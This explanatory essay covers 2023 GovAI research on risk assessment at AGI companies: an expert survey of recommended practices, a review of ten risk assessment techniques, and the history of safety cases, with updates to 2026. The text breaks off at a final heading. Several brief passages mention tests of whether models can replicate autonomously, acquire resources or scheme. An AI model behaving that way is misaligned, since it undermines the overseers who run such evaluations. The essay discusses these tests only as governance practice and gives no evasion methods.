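# How 2023 reviews brought risk assessment from safety-critical industries to AGI companies

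## Risk assessment, safety cases and AI companies in 2023

Risk assessment is the part of risk management in which an organisation works out what could go wrong, how it might happen, how likely and serious it would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. Banks, airlines, nuclear operators and biological laboratories all have established methods for doing this. In 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, asked what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could learn from these methods. They used "AGI" to mean AI systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and they were thinking mainly of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

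In May 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported what 51 experts thought AGI companies should do. In July, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed ten risk assessment techniques and explained how an AGI company might use each. The July paper focused on catastrophic risk, loosely defined as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order.

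### The three steps of a risk assessment

Koessler and Schuett take most of their vocabulary from ISO 31000, the risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Risk management* (2018) offers guidelines for any organisation in any sector, but a company cannot obtain a certificate for following them. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023 and has since marked it for revision.

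The standard divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Take a factory that keeps a flammable solvent in an outdoor tank. (The factory and all its figures are invented.)

In the identification step, the staff look for ways the tank could hurt someone. They walk round the site, read old incident logs and talk to the drivers who deliver the solvent. One risk they find is that a driver could overfill the tank because the level gauge has stuck. Solvent would overflow and a spark could light the vapour. ISO says the search should include risks whose sources are outside the organisation's control, and should allow for the searchers' biases.

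Analysis is the attempt to understand each risk's causes, consequences and likelihood, and how well the existing controls work. A control is any measure meant to make an undesired event less likely or less harmful. Here the only control is an alarm that sounds when the tank is nearly full. Suppose drivers fill the tank 100 times a year, the gauge sticks on one filling in 1,000, and the alarm fails one time in 100 when it should sound. An overflow happens only if both fail, so the expected number of overflows per year is 100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one every 1,000 years. If one overflow in ten catches fire, the factory can expect a fire every 10,000 years. Two people usually stand near the tank during a delivery, and a fire could kill both.

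Evaluation compares this result with a criterion that the company set beforehand. If the company has decided not to accept a fire that could kill someone more often than once in 100,000 years, the tank is ten times over the limit. ISO lists several decisions that might follow, including doing nothing further, analysing the risk in more depth, considering ways to reduce it, and reconsidering the objective itself (the factory might do without the solvent). If the company fits an automatic shut-off valve that fails one time in 100, the figure drops to one fire in a million years. ISO classes fitting the valve as risk treatment rather than assessment, and covers it in a separate clause.

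The multiplication is valid only if the gauge, the alarm and the valve fail independently of one another. The limit of one fire in 100,000 years is also open to question, because it reflects the company's risk tolerance, the level of risk it is prepared to bear, rather than a result of the analysis. ISO lets the organisation choose that level but advises it to consider its obligations and the views of the people affected. This may be acceptable for a solvent tank, but it is less so when the people who might die are members of the public who had no say.

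The example is also easier to quantify than AI risk, because engineers have long counted stuck gauges, whereas nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to estimate a frequency from. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a problem when the consequences are severe, and says that combining techniques generally gives more insight. Koessler and Schuett likewise advise AGI companies not to rely on a single technique.

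### What a safety case adds

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. This definition paraphrases the one in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a later GovAI paper on the most capable general-purpose models, whose definition follows the UK Ministry of Defence's. The paper divides a safety case into four parts: a claim that the system meets some safety objective, an argument for that claim, the evidence supporting the argument, and a statement of the conditions under which all of this holds. Usually the developer or operator writes the case before a big decision, such as whether to switch a system on, and somebody else reviews it before it reaches the decision-maker.

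The factory's risk assessment found a risk of one fire in a million years, which is below the limit. To turn this into a safety case, the company would have to claim that the tank is safe enough to operate with this solvent at no more than 100 fillings a year. It would argue that a fire needs an overflow, that an overflow needs three devices to fail during the same delivery, and that the three fail independently. As evidence, it would provide test records and a wiring diagram. An inspector who reads the diagram may notice that the alarm and the valve take their signal from the same sensor. A fault in that sensor would disable both, so the valve adds almost no protection and the real figure is back near one fire in 10,000 years. Given only the original figure, the inspector could have accepted or doubted it but would not have known which assumption to check.

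A careful risk assessment also records its assumptions, as ISO asks, so the distinction between risk assessments and safety cases is less sharp than the example suggests. The main difference is the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues describe a starting presumption that the system is unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly otherwise. Relevant information and a list of good practices followed do not meet that burden on their own, because someone still has to explain why they make the system safe enough.

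Risk assessment and safety cases complement each other. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write from the older discipline of safety assurance and argue that any worthwhile safety case depends on risk management. Without it, they warn, a company produces "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided. On this view, a 2023 paper on risk assessment can supply much of the material for later safety cases without proposing one itself.

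### Where safety cases come from

Safety cases developed mostly in Britain, and accidents drove much of that development. After a plutonium production pile at Windscale burned for several hours in 1957, Britain passed its first Nuclear Installations Act and set up a nuclear inspectorate (*UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, Nuclear Engineering International). Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety cases to the nuclear industry in 1965, the same year as the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) explains that the Act requires a nuclear plant to hold a licence, and that a standard condition of the licence requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still uses such licence conditions, which also require operators to review their safety cases periodically.

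Chemical sites came next, with a weaker requirement. An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 workers in 1974, and two years later an accident at Seveso in Italy released dioxin. A European directive followed, and from 1984 British rules required manufacturers to write a safety report on their major hazards. Wilkinson counts these reports as safety cases. Barrell (1992), who ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, was stricter. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, he pointed out that the chemical reports only had to give certain information. An offshore operator would have to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and the regulator would have to accept or reject the demonstration.

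Offshore regulation changed after Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, was destroyed on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in November 1990 and recommended that every installation have a safety case. Parliament and the regulator acted fairly quickly. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), no one could lawfully operate an installation on the UK continental shelf without an accepted safety case after 30 November 1995. HSE kept this central requirement when new regulations replaced the old ones in 2006.

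In 1995 HSE thought the safety case regulations were working, and estimated that they would cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of that year. However, its evidence of a substantial fall in risk came from risk figures in a limited number of the safety cases themselves, not from accident counts. Of 21 companies in an outside survey, nine acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while most of the others credited Cullen's report. Wilkinson describes one operator that, while preparing its case, realised that long stretches of pressure relief pipework on a 1970s platform had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent some £6 million fixing this. He thinks the main benefit of safety cases is that operators discover such problems themselves before the regulator reads the case. He also reports that the cases for well-run installations were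 sometimes poor, and those for poor installations sometimes flattering.

The standard warning about safety cases comes from military aviation. In September 2006 leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe on an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017) retold the accident to nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. According to *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the consultancy Risktec's account of his 2009 review, the British military had introduced its safety case regime only in 2002, and Haddon-Cave was scathing about a culture of paper safety within it. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, admit there is little empirical evidence that they work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

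### Spring and summer of 2023

None of these requirements bound AI companies in the spring of 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March. Schuett and colleagues write that, over a few months, powerful systems went into products that millions of people used, and some leading companies became more explicit that AGI was their ultimate goal. The White House had voiced concern, the European Union was debating how its proposed AI Act should treat general-purpose systems, and the British government had announced upcoming AI regulations in a white paper.

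The companies were already doing some risk assessment. Before releasing GPT-4 and Claude, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, early access to test whether the models could replicate autonomously and acquire resources. This was a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Some companies also carried out broader risk assessments before deployment. But each company chose its own approach, and Schuett and colleagues wrote that "best practices have not yet emerged". They knew of related projects, such as shared protocols for large models at the Partnership on AI, a multistakeholder body, but of no independent effort aimed specifically at organisations trying to build AGI.

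The GovAI team had a simple model of how such practices become binding. Companies experiment, best practices emerge from the experiments, standards bodies write them down, and legislators put the standards into law. The team meant its survey to help best practices emerge, though it acknowledged that the stages overlap in reality. Between 26 April and 8 May, it asked 92 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI companies should do. (The paper's term for these companies is "AGI labs", and it includes Microsoft and Meta.) Almost all of the 51 who replied wanted risk assessments before deployment. Their agreement left open how companies should assess risks, which the July review took up.

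Koessler and Schuett cite a recent statement in which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who as heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have to act on any risk assessment.

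Jonas Schuett led the survey and co-wrote the review, which Leonie Koessler worked on during a GovAI fellowship in the winter of 2023. The review cites the survey as a reason it was needed. That support comes from the same institution, although the opinions are those of the survey's 51 respondents.

Koessler and Schuett drew on four industries: finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. The chemical industry, despite the prominence of Flixborough and Seveso in the history of industrial safety, enters only through particular techniques and examples. One is the hazard and operability study, which has roots in chemical engineering and which the review mentions among earlier attempts to apply safety engineering to AI.

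Koessler and Schuett wrote that risk managers in other industries would find the techniques obvious. They called this a "feature, not a bug", since they wanted to make sure that AGI companies knew what other industries already did. They also said that the techniques would not be sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI, and that companies should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities as well. The ten techniques do not include the safety case, but both men co-authored the GovAI paper that recommended it for frontier AI a year later.

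## What 51 experts agreed on in spring 2023

Each of the 50 statements in the GovAI survey described something AGI companies should do, usually in a sentence or two. The practices ranged from assessing a model's risks before release to running background checks on board members. Schuett and colleagues drew the statements from individual companies' existing practices, companies' announced plans, proposals in the AI governance literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. OpenAI, for example, had said it planned to commission third-party audits of models. The team did not search other hazardous industries for practices, although a few statements describe structures that banks have long had, such as a board risk committee.

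A list compiled this way tends to include ideas that people in the field already like and omit ideas they have not come across.

The team used purposive sampling, which means it selected people for what they know instead of at random. It first picked sectors (AGI companies, universities, civil society and a small remainder), then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added some experts from elsewhere. It judged expertise mainly by publications and roles. The response rate was 55.4%, which is high compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers. Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AGI companies, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or other non-profits, and a few belonged to more than one group.

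Thirty-three respondents let the team publish their names. Eleven of them gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one gave Anthropic. None gave OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta, though some of the 18 anonymous respondents may have worked at those companies. The list also includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Toby Ord, and Robert Trager, who was at GovAI itself.

Respondents rated each statement on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They could also answer "I don't know", which the team excluded from the means. Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 optional, so some results come from only 36 to 39 people. The team collected 2,285 ratings, or about 45 per person, and the median respondent finished in 11 minutes. This works out at roughly 15 seconds per statement, which is enough time to approve of an idea but hardly enough to think through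 how a company would carry it out.

### The ratings

The experts agreed with almost all of the 50 statements. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. The mean rating was 1.39, a little under halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". A majority supported every practice except notifying other companies before deploying powerful models. Supporters of that practice still outnumbered opponents by about three to one, and the rest were neutral or did not know.

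The five practices with the highest mean ratings each had support from 50 of the 51 respondents. They were pre-deployment risk assessment, dangerous capability evaluations, third-party model audits, safety restrictions on who can use a model and how, and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. The table gives the results for these five and some of the other statements that matter most for risk assessment.

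| Practice | Mean | Agree | Disagree | Don't know | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 1.90 | 98.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.88 | 98.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 51 |
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 51 |
| Safety restrictions | 1.80 | 98.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51 |
| Red teaming | 1.76 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 51 |
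| Pre-training risk assessment | 1.65 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 51 |
| Publishing internal risk assessments | 1.43 | 86.5% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 37 |
| No open-sourcing unless shown to be safe | 1.25 | 84.3% | 13.7% | 0.0% | 51 |
| Enterprise risk management | 1.00 | 56.9% | 5.9% | 25.5% | 51 |
| Treating internal deployments like external ones | 0.97 | 77.8% | 8.3% | 2.8% | 36 |
| Notifying other companies before deployment | 0.44 | 42.1% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 38 |

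The experts agreed with some things the companies already did. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all working on dangerous capability evaluations, and all three used red teams. The experts also supported pre-training risk assessment, although the team could find no public information about any company doing it. Of the 51 respondents, 48 agreed that companies should assess risks before training, even though there is no finished model to test at that stage.

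Respondents from AGI companies were the most favourable group, with a mean of 1.54 across all statements, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. Schuett and colleagues report that company staff differed significantly from both other groups, and suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. Their analysis makes these differences look more certain than they are, because it must have treated every rating as a separate observation, even though one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. The Mann-Whitney test they used counts how often a value from one group exceeds a value from the other. With one score per person, the test statistic for 25 company respondents and 13 academics could not exceed 25 × 13 = 325, but the published figure is 325,295.

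The team found no significant differences between sectors on individual statements, though some of the gaps are suggestive. Mean agreement with pausing development when a model proves dangerous enough was 1.36 among company staff and 1.91 among academics and civil society respondents. For notifying a state actor before deployment, the means were 0.55 and 1.23. Company staff agreed more with letting researchers from rival companies scrutinise a model (1.22 against 0.25). They may have preferred outside checks by peers who could not stop a project, but with such small groups the pattern could also be chance.

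### Enterprise risk management

Only 56.9% of respondents agreed that AGI companies should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, although this was the statement closest to ordinary practice in older industries. Such a framework covers all of an organisation's risks, so that senior management and the board can see them together. The statement's mean score was 1.00, and 13 of the 51 respondents answered "I don't know", more than for any other statement.

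This reflects unfamiliarity more than opposition. Of the 38 people who gave a rating, 29 (76%) agreed and only three disagreed. The statement gave ISO 31000 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as examples of suitable frameworks. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents knew neither, and say they should have described the concept more accessibly.

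The experts agreed almost unanimously with the top-ranked statement, which asked companies to "identify, analyze, and evaluate risks" from powerful models. These are the three steps of ISO 31000, yet a quarter of the experts answered "I don't know" when asked whether a company should adopt a framework like it. That answer was most common among respondents from AGI companies, who would have to use such a framework. Eight of these 25 respondents answered "I don't know", and the mean score among the other 17 was 0.71.

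A similarly worded statement on information security, which also named two standards as examples, had a mean of 1.48 and seven "I don't know" answers. Technology companies have used security standards for years, so respondents had presumably encountered them at work.

Respondents also supported companies having a board risk committee (1.39), a chief risk officer (1.38) and an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board (1.29). As far as the researchers could tell from public information, none of the AGI companies had any of these. They called this a noticeable gap and advised companies to seriously consider all three, along with a customised enterprise risk management framework.

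### The statements closest to a safety case

The term "safety case" does not appear in the survey paper. Safety cases are not among the practices in its 50 statements, or among the 50 further practices that respondents suggested when asked what was missing.

Two respondents suggested "merge and assist" clauses, under which a company would stop competing with a rival that was close to AGI and help it instead. Others suggested protection for whistleblowers, realistic models of how AI could cause a catastrophe, or public predictions of how often harmful incidents would occur. Another suggestion was an annual report comparing a company's predicted impacts with its actual ones, together with the evidence and assumptions behind them. This partly resembles a safety case, but the report would not be tied to a particular release, and nobody would have to accept it before the company went ahead.

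The team reworded every suggestion to protect anonymity and did not publish the originals, so a respondent could have used the term without anyone outside the team knowing. This seems unlikely, because the team kept other specialist terms in the reworded list, including "Three Lines of Defense", a model from corporate risk management.

Two of the original statements contain parts of a safety case. The first is that companies should publish the results of their internal risk assessments, including "a justification of why the lab is willing to accept remaining risks", unless publication would unduly reveal proprietary information or itself create significant risks. Of the 37 people who answered, 32 agreed.

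A justification of this kind goes beyond a list of tests, since someone has to explain why the remaining risk is tolerable, but it falls short of a safety case. The owner of the solvent tank in the earlier example could publish the tank's fire risk and justify accepting it because the solvent is profitable, without arguing that the tank is safe enough. The statement also doesn't specify whether publication should come before the deployment decision, and it gives nobody the power to reject the justification. Because it combines publication, two exceptions and a justification, there is no way to know which part the 32 were agreeing with.

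The second statement comes closer on the burden of proof, because it opposes open-sourcing a powerful model until the company has shown that this would be "sufficiently safe". Open-sourcing means publishing a model so that others can download, run and modify it, after which the developer cannot take it back. By default, the model is not released, and the developer has to justify releasing it. Buhl and colleagues later proposed the same starting point for safety cases in general.

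This statement had a mean score of 1.25. Seven respondents (13.7%) disagreed, one of the highest shares in the survey. They may have objected to putting the burden on developers or valued open models, which let independent researchers study and improve AI without a company's permission, but the team did not ask for reasons. The statement also did not specify who would judge the demonstration or what "sufficiently safe" meant, so the 43 people who agreed could have had very different standards in mind.

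For models that a company keeps under its own control, the burden was mostly to show danger rather than safety. Respondents gave a mean of 1.61 to pausing development if a company detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Under that rule, a company can continue until someone finds a danger, even if its evaluations are too weak to find one. Even the top-rated statement, on pre-deployment risk assessment, only requires "extensive measures" to assess the risks. A company could take such measures, conclude that its model was very dangerous, and release it anyway without violating the statement. Other statements filled some of the gaps, for instance by calling for safety restrictions, but none made deployment in general conditional on a demonstration of safety.

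The experts were not asked about safety cases, so the survey cannot show that they rejected the idea or thought it premature. It does show that the idea was not prominent enough among AI governance researchers in spring 2023 to reach the list of 50 practices or the list of 50 more. At least one person the team thanked for suggestions, Joshua Clymer, was writing about safety cases within a year.

### How far to trust the agreement

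Schuett and colleagues think their abstract wording raised the level of agreement, and they are probably right. It is easier to agree that companies should commission third-party audits than to agree on who should do them, what the auditors should be allowed to see, and whether a release should wait until they finish. The statements also gave no dates, so one respondent may have been thinking of the next year or two and another of a time when AGI was close.

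The survey did not capture costs. A respondent could support all 50 practices without considering which ones a company should drop if it had money and staff for only 20. The ranking reflects how much respondents supported each practice, not how much risk it would remove, so the scores of 1.90 for risk assessment and 1.76 for red teaming don't show that risk assessment prevents more harm.

A more serious problem for anyone interested in lessons from other industries is that none of the 33 named respondents gave an aviation, nuclear or chemical organisation as an affiliation. The team had looked for people with a track record in AGI safety and governance, and it acknowledges that its idea of a leading expert was subjective and probably biased towards people it knew. People who cared about the topic may also have been more likely to reply. The team recommends that future surveys include safety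 engineers and experts from other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. Such people would have recognised enterprise risk management, and some would have written or reviewed safety cases for a living.

Despite these limitations, the answers are useful evidence of which practices would have met little resistance in principle. The practices needed support from the people who were going to build AGI or advise governments about it, and half the sample worked at the companies in question. But the sample was poorly placed to judge whether the list was complete or whether the practices worked.

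The team also invited the same 92 people to an online workshop on 5 May, while the survey was still open, and 21 came. The seven authors moderated the discussion and reminded everyone to fill in the survey, so some respondents may have answered after an hour of talking with the people who wrote the questions.

The workshop is the best record of the practical difficulties that the ratings leave out. Participants discussed obstacles to best practices, and one of them distinguished between obstacles to working out what the practices should be and obstacles to getting companies to follow them. The first kind included the lack of criteria for judging audits and evaluations, disagreement over the meaning of "AGI", and how fast the field was changing. The second kind mostly involved incentives. A company might accept lower profits for more safety only if its rivals did too, and it might worry that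 a less responsible competitor would develop AGI first. Cooperation between companies could also raise antitrust problems.

Participants also raised the concern of liability, since someone can use a company's disclosure of a risk against it in court. This applies to the statement about publishing risk assessments, because a company's written explanation of why it accepted a risk would help a claimant if the harm occurred. The survey statement made an exception for proprietary information but none for legal exposure.

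The questions that participants wanted researchers to answer included how to test whether an AI system is aligned (pursues the goals its developers intend), using a test that could come out negative. Participants also asked how companies should set thresholds and adjust them over time, and how outsiders could scrutinise a model without learning sensitive information. Other questions were what a robust auditing system would look like and what AI could learn about auditing from other industries. The July review took up a broader version of that last question. Its lead author, Leonie Koessler, had provided research assistance and detailed feedback on the survey.

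### Later surveys of experts

Later researchers have surveyed larger groups on narrower questions. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts rated 98 statements between August and October 2024, and the public could contribute through a separate consultation. The experts generally agreed that several kinds of threshold are necessary, each with its own purpose, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. Their agreement is progress on one of the workshop's questions. A risk assessment needs a threshold for its evaluation step, and a safety case needs one to define "safe enough". In both cases, somebody still has to show that the system stays within the threshold.

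A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses. Its 272 participants judged how severe various risks are, who is vulnerable to them and who is responsible for dealing with them. The researchers did not ask how feasible or effective particular countermeasures would be, so the results cannot be used to judge safety cases or any of the practices in the 2023 survey. They suggest a separate Delphi study of countermeasures.

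MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the same study, reports that participants compared business as usual with a scenario in which organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They expected those efforts to make the harms less severe, but still put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5% for all 24 risks, and above 10% for several, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. These figures are judgements, not measured frequencies, and the experts differed sharply over how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. If the estimates are even roughly right, broad agreement on sensible practices does not guarantee an acceptable level of risk.

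*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, collects expert opinions and invites readers to send in more. The experts disagreed about whether safety cases would make frontier AI much safer. They came closer to agreeing that methodology, basic science and solutions to technical safety problems were missing. They thought developers could build some safety cases before AI posed catastrophic risks, but that comprehensive ones were unlikely for at least four years. An open collection of opinions is weaker evidence than a survey with a defined sample. Still, the disagreement makes it doubtful that safety cases would have reached 98% agreement if the 2023 survey had included them, at least in wording specific enough to commit a company to something.

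### The top-rated practices in 2026

Of the practices the experts recommended, the companies have gone furthest with dangerous capability evaluations. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of whether its frontier models can do AI research autonomously and whether they scheme or are otherwise misaligned. It also commends Anthropic's elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do so that a test does not underestimate it. The 2023 survey's list of practices did not include tracking how well models could automate AI research, but a respondent suggested it.

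Third-party audits have moved more slowly. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues found that OpenAI planned to commission audits of its models, but could find no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. By July 2026 Anthropic's safety framework, which sets out how the company will manage severe risks, included commitments to third-party audits. However, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, still found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the 2023 survey's second author, Noemi Dreksler, proposes that outsiders rigorously assess a company's safety and security practices. This is broader than auditing a model, and in the 2023 survey third-party audits of a company's governance were less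 popular than audits of its models, with a mean of 1.34 against 1.80.

Risk assessment, the most popular practice, is harder to check from outside. The five companies have published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approach. But the institute also found that these frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and do not always make clear who has the authority to decide. Without a threshold, a company can identify and analyse a risk but has nothing fixed to compare it with, so whoever is in charge evaluates the risk at their own discretion.

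Half a year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) was harsher. Its expert panel reviewed eight companies and found critical gaps in risk management and safety planning. When the institute released the index, Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, also reported some progress on transparency, since five companies had answered the institute's questionnaire for the first time. The questions covered external safety testing before deployment and internal deployments, which respondents in 2023 had ranked near the bottom. These judgements come from one organisation and depend partly on what companies choose to disclose, but they suggest that near-unanimous support in 2023 was not enough to make companies carry out the practices well.

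According to the November update of *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), several leading developers now refer to safety cases in their risk management frameworks. The 2023 list did not include this practice. Some developers use safety cases, or an equivalent analysis, to justify the safeguards they apply when a model reaches a given capability threshold. Adoption is limited and inconsistent, and experts dispute whether the method suits general-purpose AI. The update also cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on how they manage AI risks. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls made a difference in practice.

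## How the review chose ten techniques from more than a hundred

Koessler and Schuett started with IEC 31010:2019, the companion standard to ISO 31000, in which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describes popular risk assessment techniques from many industries. They then read textbooks and international agencies' guidelines and consulted risk management experts to find more techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. All four industries have a long tradition of risk assessment, and all except finance are safety-critical. The search produced more than 100 techniques, but the standard already contained most of the popular ones.

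The review covers ten techniques, and an appendix explains in a line or two why it excluded each of 35 others. More than 50 appear in neither list, presumably because they were less popular. Readers can check the reasons for rejecting the 35, but they cannot repeat the search or see all its results. Koessler and Schuett also left out techniques developed specifically for AI, such as dangerous capability evaluations, and techniques from information security, such as red teaming.

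### Reasons for excluding a technique

The review is about harm to society, so it leaves out techniques that cover only a company's own losses. One example is business impact analysis, in which a company identifies its critical processes so it can plan for disruptions.

It also leaves out techniques that neglect very unlikely but extremely harmful events, such as value at risk, a common measure in finance. If a bank's value at risk for one day is £10 million at the 95% level, the bank should lose more than £10 million on only one day in 20. The figure doesn't show how much more, so the loss on a bad day could be £11 million or £1 billion. Expected shortfall, a related measure, corrects this by averaging the losses in the worst 5% of cases. Koessler and Schuett excluded it anyway, because it is limited to financial risks. An analyst could apply the same formula to deaths, but would need a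 probability distribution of deaths from AI, which nobody has.

Monte Carlo simulation met the same objection about rare events. An analyst runs a model thousands of times with random inputs and looks at the spread of outcomes. If a catastrophe has a one in a million chance in any run, 10,000 runs have a 99% chance of not including one.

Many techniques from aviation, nuclear power and laboratories help people perform routine tasks reliably. Koessler and Schuett excluded these because AGI companies did not seem to have routine tasks in which an employee's mistake could lead to catastrophe. Finally, they excluded many techniques developed to assess hardware reliability. Most of these work for other problems too, but the two researchers thought hardware failures mattered much less for catastrophic risks from AI. Like the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf, they also doubted that such techniques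 suited systems this complex.

These four grounds account for 15 of the 35 rejections in the appendix. In most of the other 20 cases, the technique overlapped with another one or was too general to use alone.

### What the authors looked for

Koessler and Schuett prioritised techniques that can deal with interactions between events, since an AI catastrophe could have technical, economic and political causes at once. For this reason they added system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the IEC standard does not list. They also favoured techniques that combine the views of people with different knowledge, and forward-looking techniques, because no AI catastrophe has ever happened and one probably would not happen twice.

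The review preferred qualitative techniques to quantitative ones because the likelihood of such catastrophes is so hard to quantify. It still included some that can produce numbers, on the grounds that trying to quantify a risk makes concerns more concrete and easier to compare. Where several techniques were very similar, it picked one to represent the rest.

| Step | Technique | What a company does | Strength of recommendation |
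|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Develops possible futures and looks for the risks in each | Recommended |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Works back from a risk to its causes by repeatedly asking why | Recommended |
| Identification | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sorts known risks into categories and looks for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Causal mapping | Draws a map of causes and consequences, including their interactions | Recommended |
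| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collects and combines expert forecasts | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how events affect each other's likelihood | Encouraged |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Maps the controls around an undesired event | Recommended |
| Analysis | STPA | Looks for ways in which the control of a system could fail | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Checklists | Gives employees standard questions for frequent decisions | Encouraged |
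| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Ranks risks by consequence and by likelihood or vulnerability | Strongly recommended |

The strength of a recommendation seems to depend on how much effort a technique takes as well as how well it suits AI. STPA and cross-impact analysis are among the best at handling interactions, which was the first priority, but both are complex and time-consuming, and they received the weakest recommendation.

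### Four omissions an engineer would notice

In its appendix, the review rejects four techniques that many safety engineers would have expected near the top of the list: fault tree analysis, event tree analysis, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Fault and event trees have a particularly long record. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces their first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

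A fault tree starts with an undesired event and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. For the solvent tank from the first section, the undesired event is an overflow. It requires the gauge to stick, the alarm to stay silent and the valve to stay open, so an AND gate joins these three failures. The alarm can fail because of its own fault or a dead sensor, so an OR gate joins those two causes. The valve also has an OR gate, with the same sensor under it.

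An engineer can then read off the smallest sets of faults that cause an overflow, known as minimal cut sets. One consists of the gauge and the sensor. The other consists of the gauge, the alarm's own fault and the valve's own fault. Suppose the gauge sticks on one filling in 1,000, the sensor is dead on nine in 1,000, and the alarm and valve each have a fault of their own on one in 1,000. The probability of an overflow per filling is then roughly

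1/1,000 × 9/1,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,

or about nine in a million. Treating the alarm and valve as independent devices that each fail one time in 100 would give one in ten million, which is about 90 times too low. The tree exposes the shared sensor only if the analyst knows about it, but drawing the tree is a good way to find out.

An event tree runs in the other direction, starting with the overflow and branching at each later question, such as whether the vapour ignites and whether anyone is nearby. In FMEA, a team divides the system into parts and records how each part could fail, why, and with what effect. HAZOP also divides the system, but a facilitator prompts the team with guide words such as "no", "less" or "more". The word "more", applied to the flow of solvent, would lead the team to consider overfilling.

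Koessler and Schuett class all four as traditional hardware techniques that may be too simplistic for catastrophic risks from AI. They also note overlap with techniques they chose. A bow tie diagram has a fault tree on its left side and an event tree on its right, and a fishbone diagram resembles a fault tree. They prefer the fishbone to HAZOP partly because the fishbone gives participants more freedom by having no fixed guide words.

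The overlap is a better reason for the exclusions than the simplicity. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that the fishbone method and bow tie analysis, which they chose, also assume linear chains of causes. A fishbone diagram is simpler than a fault tree in one important way. It has no AND gates, so it would list the stuck gauge and the dead sensor as causes of an overflow without showing that both have to occur together. Fixed guide words can also be an advantage, since they make a team consider problems it would otherwise skip. Koessler and Schuett reply that their choices add categories of causes and a focus on controls. Those additions make the fishbone and the bow tie easier to use in a first workshop, but they don't make fault trees too simple for AI.

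### Barrett and Baum's case for trees

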